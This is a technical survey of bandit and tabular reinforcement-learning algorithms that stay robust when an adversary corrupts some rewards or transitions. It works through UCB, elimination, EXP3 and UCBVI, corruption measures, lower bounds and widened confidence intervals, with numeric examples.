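# Bandit algorithms robust to corrupted rewards, and their extension to tabular Markov decision processes

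## Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one action from a fixed set and sees only that action's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. The model's first application was the design of medical trials, where each patient gets one treatment and nobody learns how the other treatments would have worked. Websites now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show.

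Most of the theory assumes either that rewards are drawn at random from fixed distributions or that an adversary can set them at will. Corruption-robust algorithms address the case in between, where rewards are mostly random but an adversary alters some of them. They build on older methods, some for bandits and some for Markov decision processes, where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

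### Random rewards

The stochastic bandit has K actions, usually called arms, and T rounds. Each arm a has its own distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know. Write μ⋆ for the highest mean. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a), is how much less it earns on average than the best arm. Regret adds up the gaps of the arms a₁, a₂, … that the learner actually plays:

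R(T) = μ⋆T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Playing an arm with gap 0.1 five hundred times therefore adds 50 to the regret. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) notes that this quantity is also called pseudo-regret. It compares mean rewards, so it excludes the randomness of individual draws.

Everything now depends on how fast an average becomes reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the average of n rewards from one arm lies within

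w(n) = √(2 log T / n)

of the true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. The range from the average minus w(n) to the average plus w(n) is the arm's confidence interval, and halving its width takes four times as many plays. Adding up the chances of failure over all arms and rounds shows that every interval contains its true mean at all times with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Since a failure can cost no more than T, it adds almost nothing to the expected regret, and the rest of the analysis can take the intervals as correct.

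Active arm elimination plays the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its whole interval lies below that of another. The best arm is never dropped. A worse arm a remains only while its interval overlaps that of the best arm, which means that Δ(a) is at most 4w(n). Solving for n gives at most about 32 log T / Δ(a)² plays. Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 32 log T / Δ(a) in total.

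The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule never eliminates an arm. In each round, the learner plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest top, which is the arm's average reward plus w(n). This sum can be large because the average is high or because the learner has rarely played the arm. If the rule picks a suboptimal arm a, the top of its interval is at least as high as the top of the best arm's interval, which is at least μ⋆. It is also at most μ(a) + 2w(n), so Δ(a) ≤ 2w(n). This allows at most 8 log T / Δ(a)² plays of arm a, which add at most 8 log T / Δ(a) to the regret. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, these bounds are about 9,200 plays and a regret of about 920, whereas playing the arm in every round would give a regret of 10,000.

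The difference between 32 and 8 comes partly from these rough proofs, but *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) also reports that elimination performs worse than UCB by a constant factor, and that it needs to know T in advance. The second limitation is minor, because a learner can guess T, then double the guess and restart each time it reaches that many rounds.

The bound is larger when the gaps are smaller. Each play of an arm with a small gap adds little regret, but the number of plays needed to tell it apart from the best arm grows with the square of 1/Δ(a). For a fixed T, the regret cannot grow indefinitely as the gaps shrink, because arms with gaps below some ε add at most εT in total. The remaining arms add at most about K log T / ε, and choosing ε to balance the two terms gives a regret of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are.

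Both rates are close to the best possible. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) restates a 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins, which shows that any strategy that does well on every problem must incur regret of order log T / Δ(a) for each worse arm, up to a factor that depends on the variance of the rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a worst-case lower bound of order √(KT). The proof uses K − 1 identical arms and one that is better by about √(K/T), a difference too small for any learner to detect within T rounds. *UCB Revisited*, by Auer and Ortner, modifies the rule and replaces the log T in its regret bound with log(TΔ²), which helps when gaps are small.

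### Adversarial rewards

In the adversarial bandit, an opponent may choose any sequence of rewards, and regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm that would have earned most over all T rounds. If the learner is predictable, the opponent can give 0 to whichever arm comes next and 1 to the others. The standard algorithm, EXP3, therefore draws its arm at random from a distribution over the K arms. It works with losses (1 minus the reward) and uses importance weighting to estimate the losses of arms it did not play. The estimate for the arm played is its loss divided by the probability of playing it, and the estimate for every other arm is 0. For example, an arm with loss 0.5 and probability 0.1 gets the estimate 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5. EXP3 then gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated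 loss), where the learning rate η sets how strongly the probabilities respond to the estimates. The expected regret is at most log K / η + ηKT/2, where the first term comes from not knowing at the start which arm is best and the second from the noise in the estimates. The best η gives a bound of √(2KT log K), which is of order √(KT) apart from the logarithm.

Neither approach suits rewards that are mostly random but sometimes corrupted. UCB and elimination rely heavily on a few early observations. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) points out that an adversary can make elimination discard the best arm by falsifying a number of early rewards of order log T. The learner never plays that arm again, so it never discovers the mistake and loses at least the smallest gap in every later round. EXP3 withstands such corruption, but its guarantee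 stays at √(KT) even when almost all rewards are uncorrupted random draws. Increasing T a hundredfold multiplies √T by 10 but adds only about 4.6 to log T. The goal is regret that is close to log T / Δ(a) on uncorrupted data and rises gradually as the adversary interferes more.

### Markov decision processes

A bandit learner faces the same choice in every round. In an episodic Markov decision process, the learner makes H choices in a row, and each choice affects which state it is in for the next. There are S states and A actions, and "tabular" means that both numbers are finite and small enough for a table. At step h the learner sees the state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The episode ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the learner plays T episodes in total.

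Suppose a machine is either worn or sound, and each episode starts with a worn machine and lasts two steps. At each step, the learner can run the machine or repair it. Running it earns 0.2 if it is worn and 1 if it is sound, and doesn't change its condition. Repairing it earns nothing, but makes a worn machine sound with probability 3/4 and leaves a sound machine sound.

A deterministic policy names one action for every state and step. The machine has 2 states, 2 steps and 2 actions, hence 2⁴ = 16 such policies, and in general there are up to A^(HS). With ten states, ten steps and two actions the count is already above 10³⁰. The value of a policy π at step h and state s, written V^π(h, s), is the total reward it earns on average from there to the end of the episode. V(h, s) without a superscript stands for the best value that any policy can reach. The Q-function Q(h, s, a) is the expected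 total from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(h, s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(h + 1, s′), and V(h, s) = the largest Q(h, s, a) over all a,

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V is 0 after the last step. One solves these equations backwards. At step 2 the best thing to do with either machine is to run it, so V(2, worn) = 0.2 and V(2, sound) = 1. At step 1, running the worn machine is worth 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and repairing it is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The best policy repairs first and runs afterwards, even though repairing earns nothing at the moment of choice.

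Regret in this setting is the sum, over the T episodes, of V(1, s₁) − V^π(1, s₁), where π is the policy the learner follows in the episode and s₁ is the episode's first state. With one state and one step per episode, the Q-function is the mean reward of each action, a policy is a choice of arm, and the problem is the stochastic bandit with K = A.

### One backward pass of UCBVI

The natural extension of UCB would treat every combination of step, state and action as an arm, but an arm's Q-value depends on optimal play later in the episode, which the learner cannot observe directly. Trying actions at random does not solve the problem either. Jamieson's university lecture *Online Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a combination lock, where only one of A actions at each of H steps is correct and only the full combination gives a reward. A random policy opens the lock with probability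 1/A^H, so the number of episodes it needs to see a single reward is exponential in H.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method on which most of the later work builds, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). Before each episode the learner counts how often it has taken action a in state s, written n(s, a), and forms the average reward r̂(s, a) and the observed transition frequencies p̂(s′ | s, a). It then solves the backward equations with these estimates and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. With Q⁺ and V⁺ for the resulting upper bounds,

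Q⁺(h, s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V⁺(h + 1, s′) + b(s, a), with a cap of H.

V⁺(h, s) is the largest Q⁺(h, s, a), and the learner plays the action that attains it. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, write the simplest bonus, up to constants, as

b(s, a) = H × min{1, √(log(SAHT/δ) / n(s, a))},

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This is the width of a bandit's confidence interval times H, because the future rewards that hang on a wrongly estimated transition can amount to H.

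Suppose that after 140 episodes the learner has run a worn machine 100 times and repaired one 100 times, with 80 successes. It has also run a sound machine 64 times and repaired a sound one 16 times. Let the average rewards equal the true ones, and set the logarithm to 1, so that the bonus is 2/√n. The pass fills in step 2 first and then uses V⁺(2, worn) = 0.4 and V⁺(2, sound) = 1.25 at step 1:

| Step and state | Action | Average reward | Estimated future | Bonus | Q⁺ | True Q |
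|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, worn | run | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2, worn | repair | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, sound | run | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2, sound | repair | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, worn | run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1, worn | repair | 0 | 1.08 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.8 |

Every upper bound lies above the true value, and the learner chooses to repair at step 1. If it had repaired a sound machine only once, the bonus for that action would be 2, and the learner would try it again on reaching a sound machine. The bonus would also raise Q⁺ for a repair at step 1 from 1.28 to 1.88. Bonuses at later steps thus raise the upper bounds at earlier ones and lead the learner towards states where it has little data, which is how UCBVI gets through the combination lock. A pass takes on the order of HS²A operations, no more than solving a known process of the same size.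 With one state and one step, UCBVI is the UCB rule.

The regret proof follows the one for bandits. As long as the upper bounds hold, the shortfall of an episode is at most the sum of the errors in Q⁺ along its path, and these errors are of the order of the bonuses plus smaller terms. Since the bonuses shrink like 1/√n, their sum over T episodes grows like √T. For this simple bonus, Azar and colleagues proved a regret of order H^(3/2)√(SAT), leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with √T. They then replaced the factor H in the bonus with the estimated spread of the next state's value. A single step can rarely change the outcome by as much as H, and the variances over an episode add up to at most the variance of its total reward. The new bonus therefore reduces the regret by a factor of √H to H√(SAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. This rate holds only from about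 H²S³A episodes, which is 200,000 for ten states, ten steps and two actions.

Some works let the transition probabilities differ from step to step. This gives the learner H times as many distributions to learn and raises the best possible order of regret to H^(3/2)√(SAT), as Jamieson states. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) confirms that UCBVI with the variance-based bonus achieves this order up to logarithmic factors.

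### Gaps of actions and gaps of policies

Logarithmic regret also carries over, but it requires defining a gap for each decision. The gap of action a in state s at step h is V(h, s) − Q(h, s, a), the loss from taking a and then acting optimally. In the example, running the worn machine at step 1 has gap 0.4, and repairing it at step 2 has gap 0.2. Jamieson shows that an action with gap Δ contributes regret of order H³ log T / Δ under UCBVI. The reasoning is the same as for an arm. Once the bonus is well below the gap, uncertainty about that action no longer adds to the bound. Actions with gap zero need separate treatment because the learner keeps playing them and their bonuses still enter the upper bounds of earlier steps.

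Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues collect both contributions in the gap complexity

G = Σ H / gap(s, a) + H² × N / gap_min.

The sum runs over the state-action pairs that are not optimal at any step, and gap(s, a) is the pair's smallest gap over all steps. N is the number of remaining pairs, and gap_min is the smallest positive gap. Without corruption, the regret is of order G log T, up to further factors of H and logarithms. For a bandit with a single best arm, G is the usual sum of 1/Δ(a) with its largest term counted twice.

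A learner can also treat each policy as an arm. The relevant gap is then the policy gap, the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the second best (policies of equal value count as one). The best policy for the machine earns 0.8. The second best differs only in repairing again after a failed first repair, and it earns 0.75. The policy gap is therefore 0.05, although every wrong action has a gap of at least 0.2, because the mistake matters only in the quarter of episodes in which the first repair fails. In general, a policy's shortfall is the sum of its action gaps, each weighted by the probability that the policy reaches the state and takes the action. If a state can be reached only through a long run of unlikely transitions, the policy gap can shrink exponentially in H while every action gap stays large.

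## How corruption is defined and what it must cost

Most later work uses the model that Lykouris and colleagues proposed in 2018. Their main example is click fraud against a website that learns from visitors' clicks which advertisement to show. A competitor can run bots that repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, until it looks unpopular. Misleading data can also arise without malice, as when a good restaurant gets poor ratings for a while because of construction next door.

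### The protocol

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner chooses a probability for each of the K arms.
2. Every arm produces a random reward from its own distribution.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may replace any of the rewards with another value between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and sees the reward of that arm only, as the adversary left it.

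Write r(t, a) for the original reward of arm a in round t and r̃(t, a) for the reward after step 3. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the corruption level C adds this up over all rounds:

C = Σ max |r̃(t, a) − r(t, a)|,

where the maximum is over arms and the sum is over rounds. If the adversary lowers one arm's reward from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises another's from 0.3 to 0.5, the round adds 0.7 to C. The smaller change costs nothing extra. The round counts in full even if the learner then plays an arm that the adversary left alone.

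Lykouris and colleagues require the total to stay within C in every possible run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the same sum but treat it as random, since the adversary may react to what the learner does. They state their bounds in terms of the value of C in the actual run. Corruption can also be counted per arm, with C(a) as the total change to arm a alone. Lykouris and colleagues show that corruption affects the regret from a wrong arm a only through the larger of C(a) and the best arm's total.

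### Ten arms and a false start

This example has ten arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds. The best arm has mean 0.5 and the other nine have mean 0.4, so each wrong arm has a gap Δ(a) of 0.1. The corruption level is either 10 or 1,000. The largest possible regret is 100,000, from playing a wrong arm in every round. The sum of log T / Δ(a) over the nine wrong arms is about 1,240, and the regret bounds for UCB and elimination without corruption are 8 and 32 times this number.

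Active arm elimination plays the arms in a fixed order, so the adversary knows which arm comes next even though it moves before the draw. Suppose it sets the reward to 0 whenever the best arm is played and to 1 whenever one particular wrong arm is played, so that their averages differ by exactly 1. After n plays of each arm, the learner drops the best arm if this difference exceeds 2w(n) = 2√(2 log T / n), which happens when n exceeds 8 log T. This takes 111 plays of each arm, or 1,110 rounds in total. Lowering a reward with mean 0.5 to 0 changes it by 0.5 on average, and raising a reward with mean 0.4 to 1 changes it by 0.6, so the total corruption is about 122.

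The adversary can now stop. The learner has nine arms left, all with mean 0.4, and loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 998,890 rounds, so its total regret is almost 100,000. A corruption budget of 1,000 is enough for eight such attacks. A budget of 10 is too small, because it can change the difference between two averages of 111 plays by at most 0.09. The budget needed grows very slowly with the number of rounds, T. Making T ten times larger adds only about 18 plays per arm, while the regret becomes ten times larger.

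The attack needs little corruption partly because the order of play is predictable. If the learner drew one of the ten arms at random in each round, the adversary would have to falsify the rewards of both arms in every round to produce the same averages. With independent rewards of 0 or 1, this would require an average corruption of 0.8 per round, or about 890 over 1,110 rounds. Many robust algorithms for this model choose their arms at random for this reason.

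### Clean and corrupted regret

Once the adversary has changed some rewards, regret can mean two things. Clean regret compares the uncorrupted means, as in the ordinary stochastic bandit. Corrupted regret compares the rewards after corruption:

max over a of Σ [r̃(t, a) − r̃(t, a_t)],

where a_t is the arm the learner plays in round t. The right choice depends on whether a false reward is worth anything to the learner. A website may be paid for a fake click, but a spam filter gains nothing from a message that fools it. Gupta and colleagues bound clean regret. Lykouris and colleagues state their main results for corrupted regret and add that the same guarantee holds for clean regret.

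Expected clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C. To see why, fix a comparison arm a and look at the difference r(t, a) − r(t, a_t) in one round. The adversary can raise one of these rewards and lower the other, so it can change the difference by at most twice the round's corruption, which adds up to at most 2C over all rounds. This holds for every comparison arm, so it also holds for the best one. In expectation, the means can replace the original rewards, because the learner draws its arm without knowing what the arms produced in that round. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same bound. Lykouris and colleagues mention a difference of C, which is how much the learner's own total reward can change, but the comparison arm's total can change by another C.

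This matters when comparing results from different papers. Some algorithms have a bound on corrupted regret of G + √(GC), ignoring logarithms, where G is the gap complexity. For large C, this is much smaller than a bound that grows linearly with C, but converting it to a bound on clean regret adds 2C, giving G + √(GC) + 2C. Since √(GC) is at most (G + C)/2, the converted bound is at most 1.5G + 2.5C, which is of order G + C. In the ten-arm example, with the logarithm included, G is about 1,240. For C = 1,000, the bound is about 2,350 on corrupted regret and 4,350 on clean regret. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, convert an earlier bound by Jin and colleagues in this way before comparing it with their own.

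### The regret that corruption forces

No learner can avoid clean regret that is linear in C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two arms, one whose true reward is always 1 and one whose true reward is always 0. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary uses 1 unit of corruption to make both rewards equal, so the learner sees the same data whichever arm is better. In at least one of the two cases, it plays the wrong arm in at least half of these rounds on average, and its clean regret is at least C/2. This holds even if the learner knows C or is allowed larger regret on uncorrupted data.

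A smaller gap does not help the learner either, because the corruption needed to disguise the best arm shrinks in proportion to the loss from each mistake. In the ten-arm example with rewards of 0 or 1, the adversary can make the best arm look like the others by turning one in five of its successes into a failure. This takes 0.1 units of corruption per round on average, so a budget of 1,000 lasts 10,000 rounds, during which the learner cannot tell the arms apart. For at least one choice of the best arm, the learner plays wrong arms in nine tenths of the rounds and loses 900 in reward.

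These examples don't give a lower bound on corrupted regret, because if all arms give the same reward after corruption, the learner loses nothing by choosing any of them. Lykouris and colleagues therefore give a separate theorem for learners that do well on uncorrupted data. It assumes that, for some constant c, the learner's expected regret is at most c log T / Δ on every two-armed problem without corruption. Then for any exponents ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, there is a corruption level C between T^ε and T^ε′, and a problem with that much corruption, on which the learner's corrupted regret is of order C with at least a constant probability.

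The proof adapts an argument by Auer and Chiang. Rewards are 0 or 1. Arm 2 has mean 1/2 and arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ, where Δ is a constant of at most 1/6. By assumption, the learner plays arm 1 at most about log T / Δ² times over the whole run. The proof divides the rounds between T^ε and T^ε′ into blocks that run from some round C to round 3C, so each block is twice as long as everything before it. There are on the order of log T blocks, so at least one contains, on average, only a constant number of plays of arm 1.

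The adversary sets C to the round at which this block starts. It then uses a different problem, in which arm 1 has mean 1/2 + Δ and is the better arm. In the first C rounds only, it corrupts arm 1's rewards so that they follow the old mean of 1/2 − Δ. The learner would have to try arm 1 often after round C to detect the improvement, but it does so only a handful of times before round 3C, and with constant probability those few rewards do not change its behaviour.

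Before round C, arm 2 has the higher corrupted reward, so the learner's corrupted regret against arm 1 may be as low as −1.1ΔC. From round C to round 3C, arm 1's total reward exceeds arm 2's by at least 1.9ΔC, and the regret grows by all but a constant of this difference. After round 3C, the regret can fall by at most log T. Together, these bounds leave a regret of about 0.8ΔC.

The theorem's premise and conclusion both limit where it applies. A second version requires only regret of order (log T)^(1+α) / Δ with α below 1, but its conclusion is slightly weaker. The theorem applies to the regret of single runs, not to expected regret. Expected corrupted regret can grow as slowly as √C, because runs in which the learner beats the best fixed arm offset the runs with large losses.

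### An adversary that sees the action first

The adversary in the protocol is weak, because it fixes the round's corruption before the learner draws its arm. A strong adversary sees the arm and its reward before deciding what to change. The names vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and use "weak" for one that ignores the learner's past actions. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) use the terms "non-cheated" and "cheated" in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

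Under a strong adversary, C counts only the changes to rewards that the learner sees, so random play no longer protects the learner. Even if the learner drew its arms at random, the attack on elimination would require C of about 122 for a strong adversary, compared with 890 for a weak one.

Wang and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can force regret of order KC, whereas they give the unavoidable regret from a weak one as order C. In their proof, with ten arms and a corruption budget C of 1,000, the best arm's true reward is always 0.1 and the others' is always 0. Whenever the learner plays the best arm, the adversary changes the reward to 0, which it can do 10,000 times. In the first 50,000 rounds, at least five arms are played no more than 10,000 times each. If the best arm is one of them, the learner has seen only zeros and has played wrong arms in at least 40,000 rounds, for a regret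 of at least 4,000. With K arms, the regret is about C(K/2 − 1).

When C is known, a learner can come close to this limit. Wang and colleagues show that elimination with wider confidence intervals has regret of order Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC. The problem is harder when C is unknown. If a learner has regret at most R on two uncorrupted arms, where arm 1 is better than arm 2 by Δ, it plays arm 2 at most R/Δ times. If the true mean of arm 2 is then raised by 2Δ, arm 2 becomes the better arm, but an adversary can hide the change by subtracting 2Δ from the reward each time arm 2 is played. The observed rewards are the same as before, so the learner still plays arm 2 at most R/Δ times. The total corruption is therefore at most 2R, yet the learner loses Δ in nearly every round.

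*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) states this as a theorem. If the uncorrupted regret is at most R, and R is at most T/16, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can force linear regret. A learner that knows C avoids this by playing arm 2 often enough to exhaust the budget. A weak adversary cannot use the same attack against a learner that plays at random, because it doesn't know when the learner will play arm 2 and would have to subtract 2Δ in every round.

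Good performance on uncorrupted data therefore makes a learner more vulnerable to corruption. If its uncorrupted regret is logarithmic, a corruption budget of order log T is enough to raise its regret to order T, so no bound of the form "a power of log T plus a power of C" can hold for unknown C. If its uncorrupted regret is of order √T, a budget of about √T is enough, so the part of the bound that depends on C must grow at least like C². Wang and colleagues state more generally that a learner with a bound of the form T^α + C^β, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, must have β ≥ 1/α.

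They also give algorithms that attain these rates. One has an additive bound and two have multiplicative ones. For the ten-arm example, leaving out constants and the logarithms in the bounds for unknown C, the results are:

| Knowledge of C | Order of the regret bound | C = 10 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC | 1,340 | 11,240 |
| Unknown, additive | √(KT) + KC² | 4,160 | 10,003,000 |
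| Unknown, multiplicative | KC√T | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Unknown, multiplicative | √(KC) × T^(2/3) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Regret cannot exceed 100,000, so only the first bound is informative for C = 1,000. For C = 10, the additive bound for unknown C is still informative.

The same pattern appears in linear bandits, where each arm has a known vector of d features and its mean reward is a linear function of them. The algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues has a regret bound of order √(dT) + d^(3/2) C log T when C is known, and the bound gains a C² term when C is unknown. The bound for known C is sublinear in T if C grows more slowly than T/log T, while the bound for unknown C requires C to grow more slowly than √T. For Markov decision processes with a strong adversary, Chen and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order √T plus the square of the total corruption.

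### Measuring corruption in a Markov decision process

All of these lower bounds also hold for Markov decision processes, because bandits are a special case of them. Defining C takes more care in this setting, where an adversary can alter transition probabilities as well as rewards, and three measures are in use.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count the episodes in which the adversary changed anything. Chen and colleagues measure the size of the changes, using C_R for rewards and C_P for transitions. An episode's contribution to C_R is the largest change in mean reward over all states and actions, summed over the H steps. Its contribution to C_P is the corresponding sum for transitions, where the size of a change is Σ |P̃(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| over all next states s′, and P̃ denotes the corrupted probabilities. At the first step, only the starting state counts.

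Wei and colleagues measure both kinds of corruption with one number. They first divide all rewards by H, so that an episode earns at most 1. They then use the Bellman operator, which takes any values V of the next states and returns, for each state and action, the expected reward plus the expected value of V at the next state. Their measure is H times the largest difference between the operator's outputs before and after corruption, over all states, all actions and all V with values between 0 and 1.

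The measures differ in the earlier example of the two-step machine, which starts each episode worn. Suppose that throughout one episode the adversary lowers the reward for running a sound machine from 1 to 0.6 and the probability that a repair succeeds from 3/4 to 1/2.

| Measure | Calculation | Contribution of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Number of corrupted episodes | | 1 |
| C_R | 0 at step 1, 0.4 at step 2 | 0.4 |
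| C_P | 0.5 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 | 1 |
| Bellman-operator measure | 2 × max(0.2, 0.25) | 0.5 |

The first step adds nothing to C_R because the machine cannot be sound yet. Each step adds 0.5 to C_P because the chance of success falls by 1/4 and the chance of failure rises by 1/4. Half of that total comes from repairs at the last step, when the condition of the machine no longer affects any reward. The Bellman measure uses the larger of two changes. The reward changes by 0.2 after division by H = 2, while the altered repair can change the expected value of the next state by up to 0.25.

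The adversary has reduced the value of the best policy from 0.8 to 0.4, which is a drop of 0.2 on the scale of Wei and colleagues. Their measure of corruption is 0.5, and it is always at least as large as the change in any policy's value. It includes the factor H because each of the H steps can add an error as large as the largest difference. The argument about clean and corrupted regret therefore works for policies as it does for arms, and the two regrets again differ by at most 2C.

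If the adversary's changes were a hundredth as large, the last three numbers would be too, but the episode would still count as one corrupted episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, a corrupted episode adds at most H to C_R and at most 2H to C_P, so a bound in terms of C_R and C_P implies one in terms of the number of corrupted episodes. The reverse doesn't hold, since tiny changes in every episode would make that number T.

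### Transitions that change in every episode

A learner can achieve sublinear regret even if an adversary completely changes the rewards in every episode, as long as the adversary controls only the rewards. Wei and colleagues list many algorithms for this setting, all of which require fixed transition probabilities. Their guarantees therefore don't apply when the adversary can also choose the transitions at will.

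The result comes from the study of Markov games, in which an opponent's actions also affect the rewards and the next state. If the opponent changes its policy between episodes, the learner's transition probabilities change too. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, showed that sublinear regret against the best response in hindsight is statistically hard to achieve in this setting. The learner lacks information, so a faster computer would not help. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) describes the obstacle more exactly as an exponential dependence on the length of the episode.

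A version of the combination lock illustrates why. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. Each step has two states, one for "correct so far" and one for "already wrong". If the labels of these states are fixed, the learner can watch where each action leads and work out the combination one step at a time. If the adversary instead swaps the two labels with probability 1/2, independently at each step after the first and in each episode, the learner is equally likely to see either label, whatever it has done. It can then learn only from the final reward, so it has to try whole combinations.

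With two actions and 30 steps, there are about a billion combinations. A learner with a million episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the right one. The fixed policy that enters the right combination earns 1 in every episode, so the learner's regret is almost certainly close to T. In principle, the learner could still achieve sublinear regret by treating every policy as an arm of an adversarial bandit, but it would need a number of episodes exponential in H.

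*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best fixed Markov policy remains intractable even when the learner can see the opponent's actions and the opponent switches between only a limited number of policies.

Research on corrupted transitions therefore assumes one true process, measures clean regret on it and lets the regret bound grow with the amount of corruption, C. When C is unknown and the adversary is weak, the target is regret of order √T + C, leaving out the dependence on S, A and H. Wei and colleagues report that this rate matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues.

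## Known corruption: wider confidence intervals and robust averages

If the learner knows C, or an upper limit on it, the simplest repair is to widen the confidence intervals. After n plays of an arm, the adversary can have changed the sum of its rewards by at most C, and so the average by at most C/n. The distance from the average to either end of the interval, previously w(n), becomes

W(n) = √(2 log T / n) + C/n.

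The first term covers the randomness of the rewards and the second covers the corruption. The wider interval contains the true mean as reliably as the original interval did without corruption. This holds even against a strong adversary, because the argument does not depend on when the adversary moves.

### Plays before elimination

As before, active arm elimination keeps a wrong arm a only while its interval overlaps that of the best arm, so Δ(a) is at most 4W(n). Multiplying by n turns this into a quadratic inequality in √n:

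Δ(a) n ≤ 4√(2 log T) × √n + 4C, which gives n ≤ 32 log T / Δ(a)² + 8C / Δ(a).

The algorithm therefore plays the arm on the order of max(log T / Δ(a)², C / Δ(a)) times. Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the arm adds at most 32 log T / Δ(a) + 8C. The gap cancels out of the corruption term because the corruption error C/n shrinks as 1/n, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n. Summing over all arms gives the previous section's bound for known C, Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC.

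Lykouris and colleagues introduced both the corruption model and the wider intervals. They first state a weaker bound of order (log T + C) / Δ(a) per arm, because their proof allows 6C / Δ(a)² plays for the corruption when 6C / Δ(a) would be enough. Later in the paper, they remark that the corruption term in the bound does not need to be divided by the gap.

The UCB rule works with the same intervals. It picks a wrong arm a only if Δ(a) ≤ 2W(n), which limits the arm's regret to 8 log T / Δ(a) + 4C. Neither algorithm needs noticeably more computation than before, since a round takes one update of an average and a comparison of at most K intervals.

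The following results are for elimination in the ten-arm example, with a million rounds and gaps of 0.1. The middle columns assume that random errors in the averages cancel out. In the fourth column, the adversary uses all of C to lower the best arm's rewards.

| Assumed C | Plays per wrong arm, no corruption | Regret, no corruption | Regret, adversary spends C | Proven limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
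| 0 | 11,050 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 39,800 |
| 10 | 11,450 | 10,300 | 10,500 | 40,500 |
| 1,000 | 41,400 | 37,200 | 49,100 | 111,800 |

The last limit is useless, because playing the ten arms in turn throughout would give a regret of only 90,000. The corresponding limit for UCB is 45,900.

### The cost of a wrong guess

On average, the confidence intervals of a wrong arm a and the best arm cannot separate until 2C/n is below the gap Δ(a). The learner therefore plays each wrong arm at least 2C/Δ(a) times and loses at least 2C in reward on it. When nobody interferes, a learner that prepares for C = 1,000 loses about 27,000 more than one that assumes no corruption. Lykouris and colleagues call this the main drawback of the method, and avoid it by running the cautious learner on only a random fraction of the rounds.

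Underestimating C is riskier than overestimating it. The attack on elimination in the previous section needed a total corruption of about 122. If the learner assumes C = 10, the same attack needs about 163, but it still makes the learner permanently eliminate the best arm.

If only the worst case over all gaps matters, a learner can assume C = √(T/K) without changing the order of its regret. That regret is of order √(KT) without corruption, apart from a logarithm, and the assumption adds a term of order KC = √(KT). With ten arms and a million rounds, this protects against any corruption up to 316. The same choice explains the additive bound √(KT) + KC² for unknown C under a strong adversary. If the true C is at most √(T/K), the first term covers the regret. If it is larger, KC² exceeds T, so the bound holds trivially.

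When the gaps are large, allowing for corruption increases regret on uncorrupted data. In the ten-arm example, assuming C = 316 roughly doubles it, from 9,950 to 19,700. The assumed C grows like √T, and so does the regret, which is therefore no longer logarithmic. Wei and colleagues instead run learners of this kind under several guesses of C and select among them.

### A larger bonus for UCBVI

The same repair applies to Markov decision processes. Let C be the number of corrupted episodes. A corrupted episode can contribute up to H false observations of a state-action pair, and each can distort the estimated total reward, which includes the immediate reward and everything after it, by at most H. After n observations of the pair, corruption therefore shifts the estimate by at most H²C/n, and adding this amount to the UCBVI bonus restores the upper bounds on the Q-function. When H = 1, the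 extra term is C/n, as in the bandit case.

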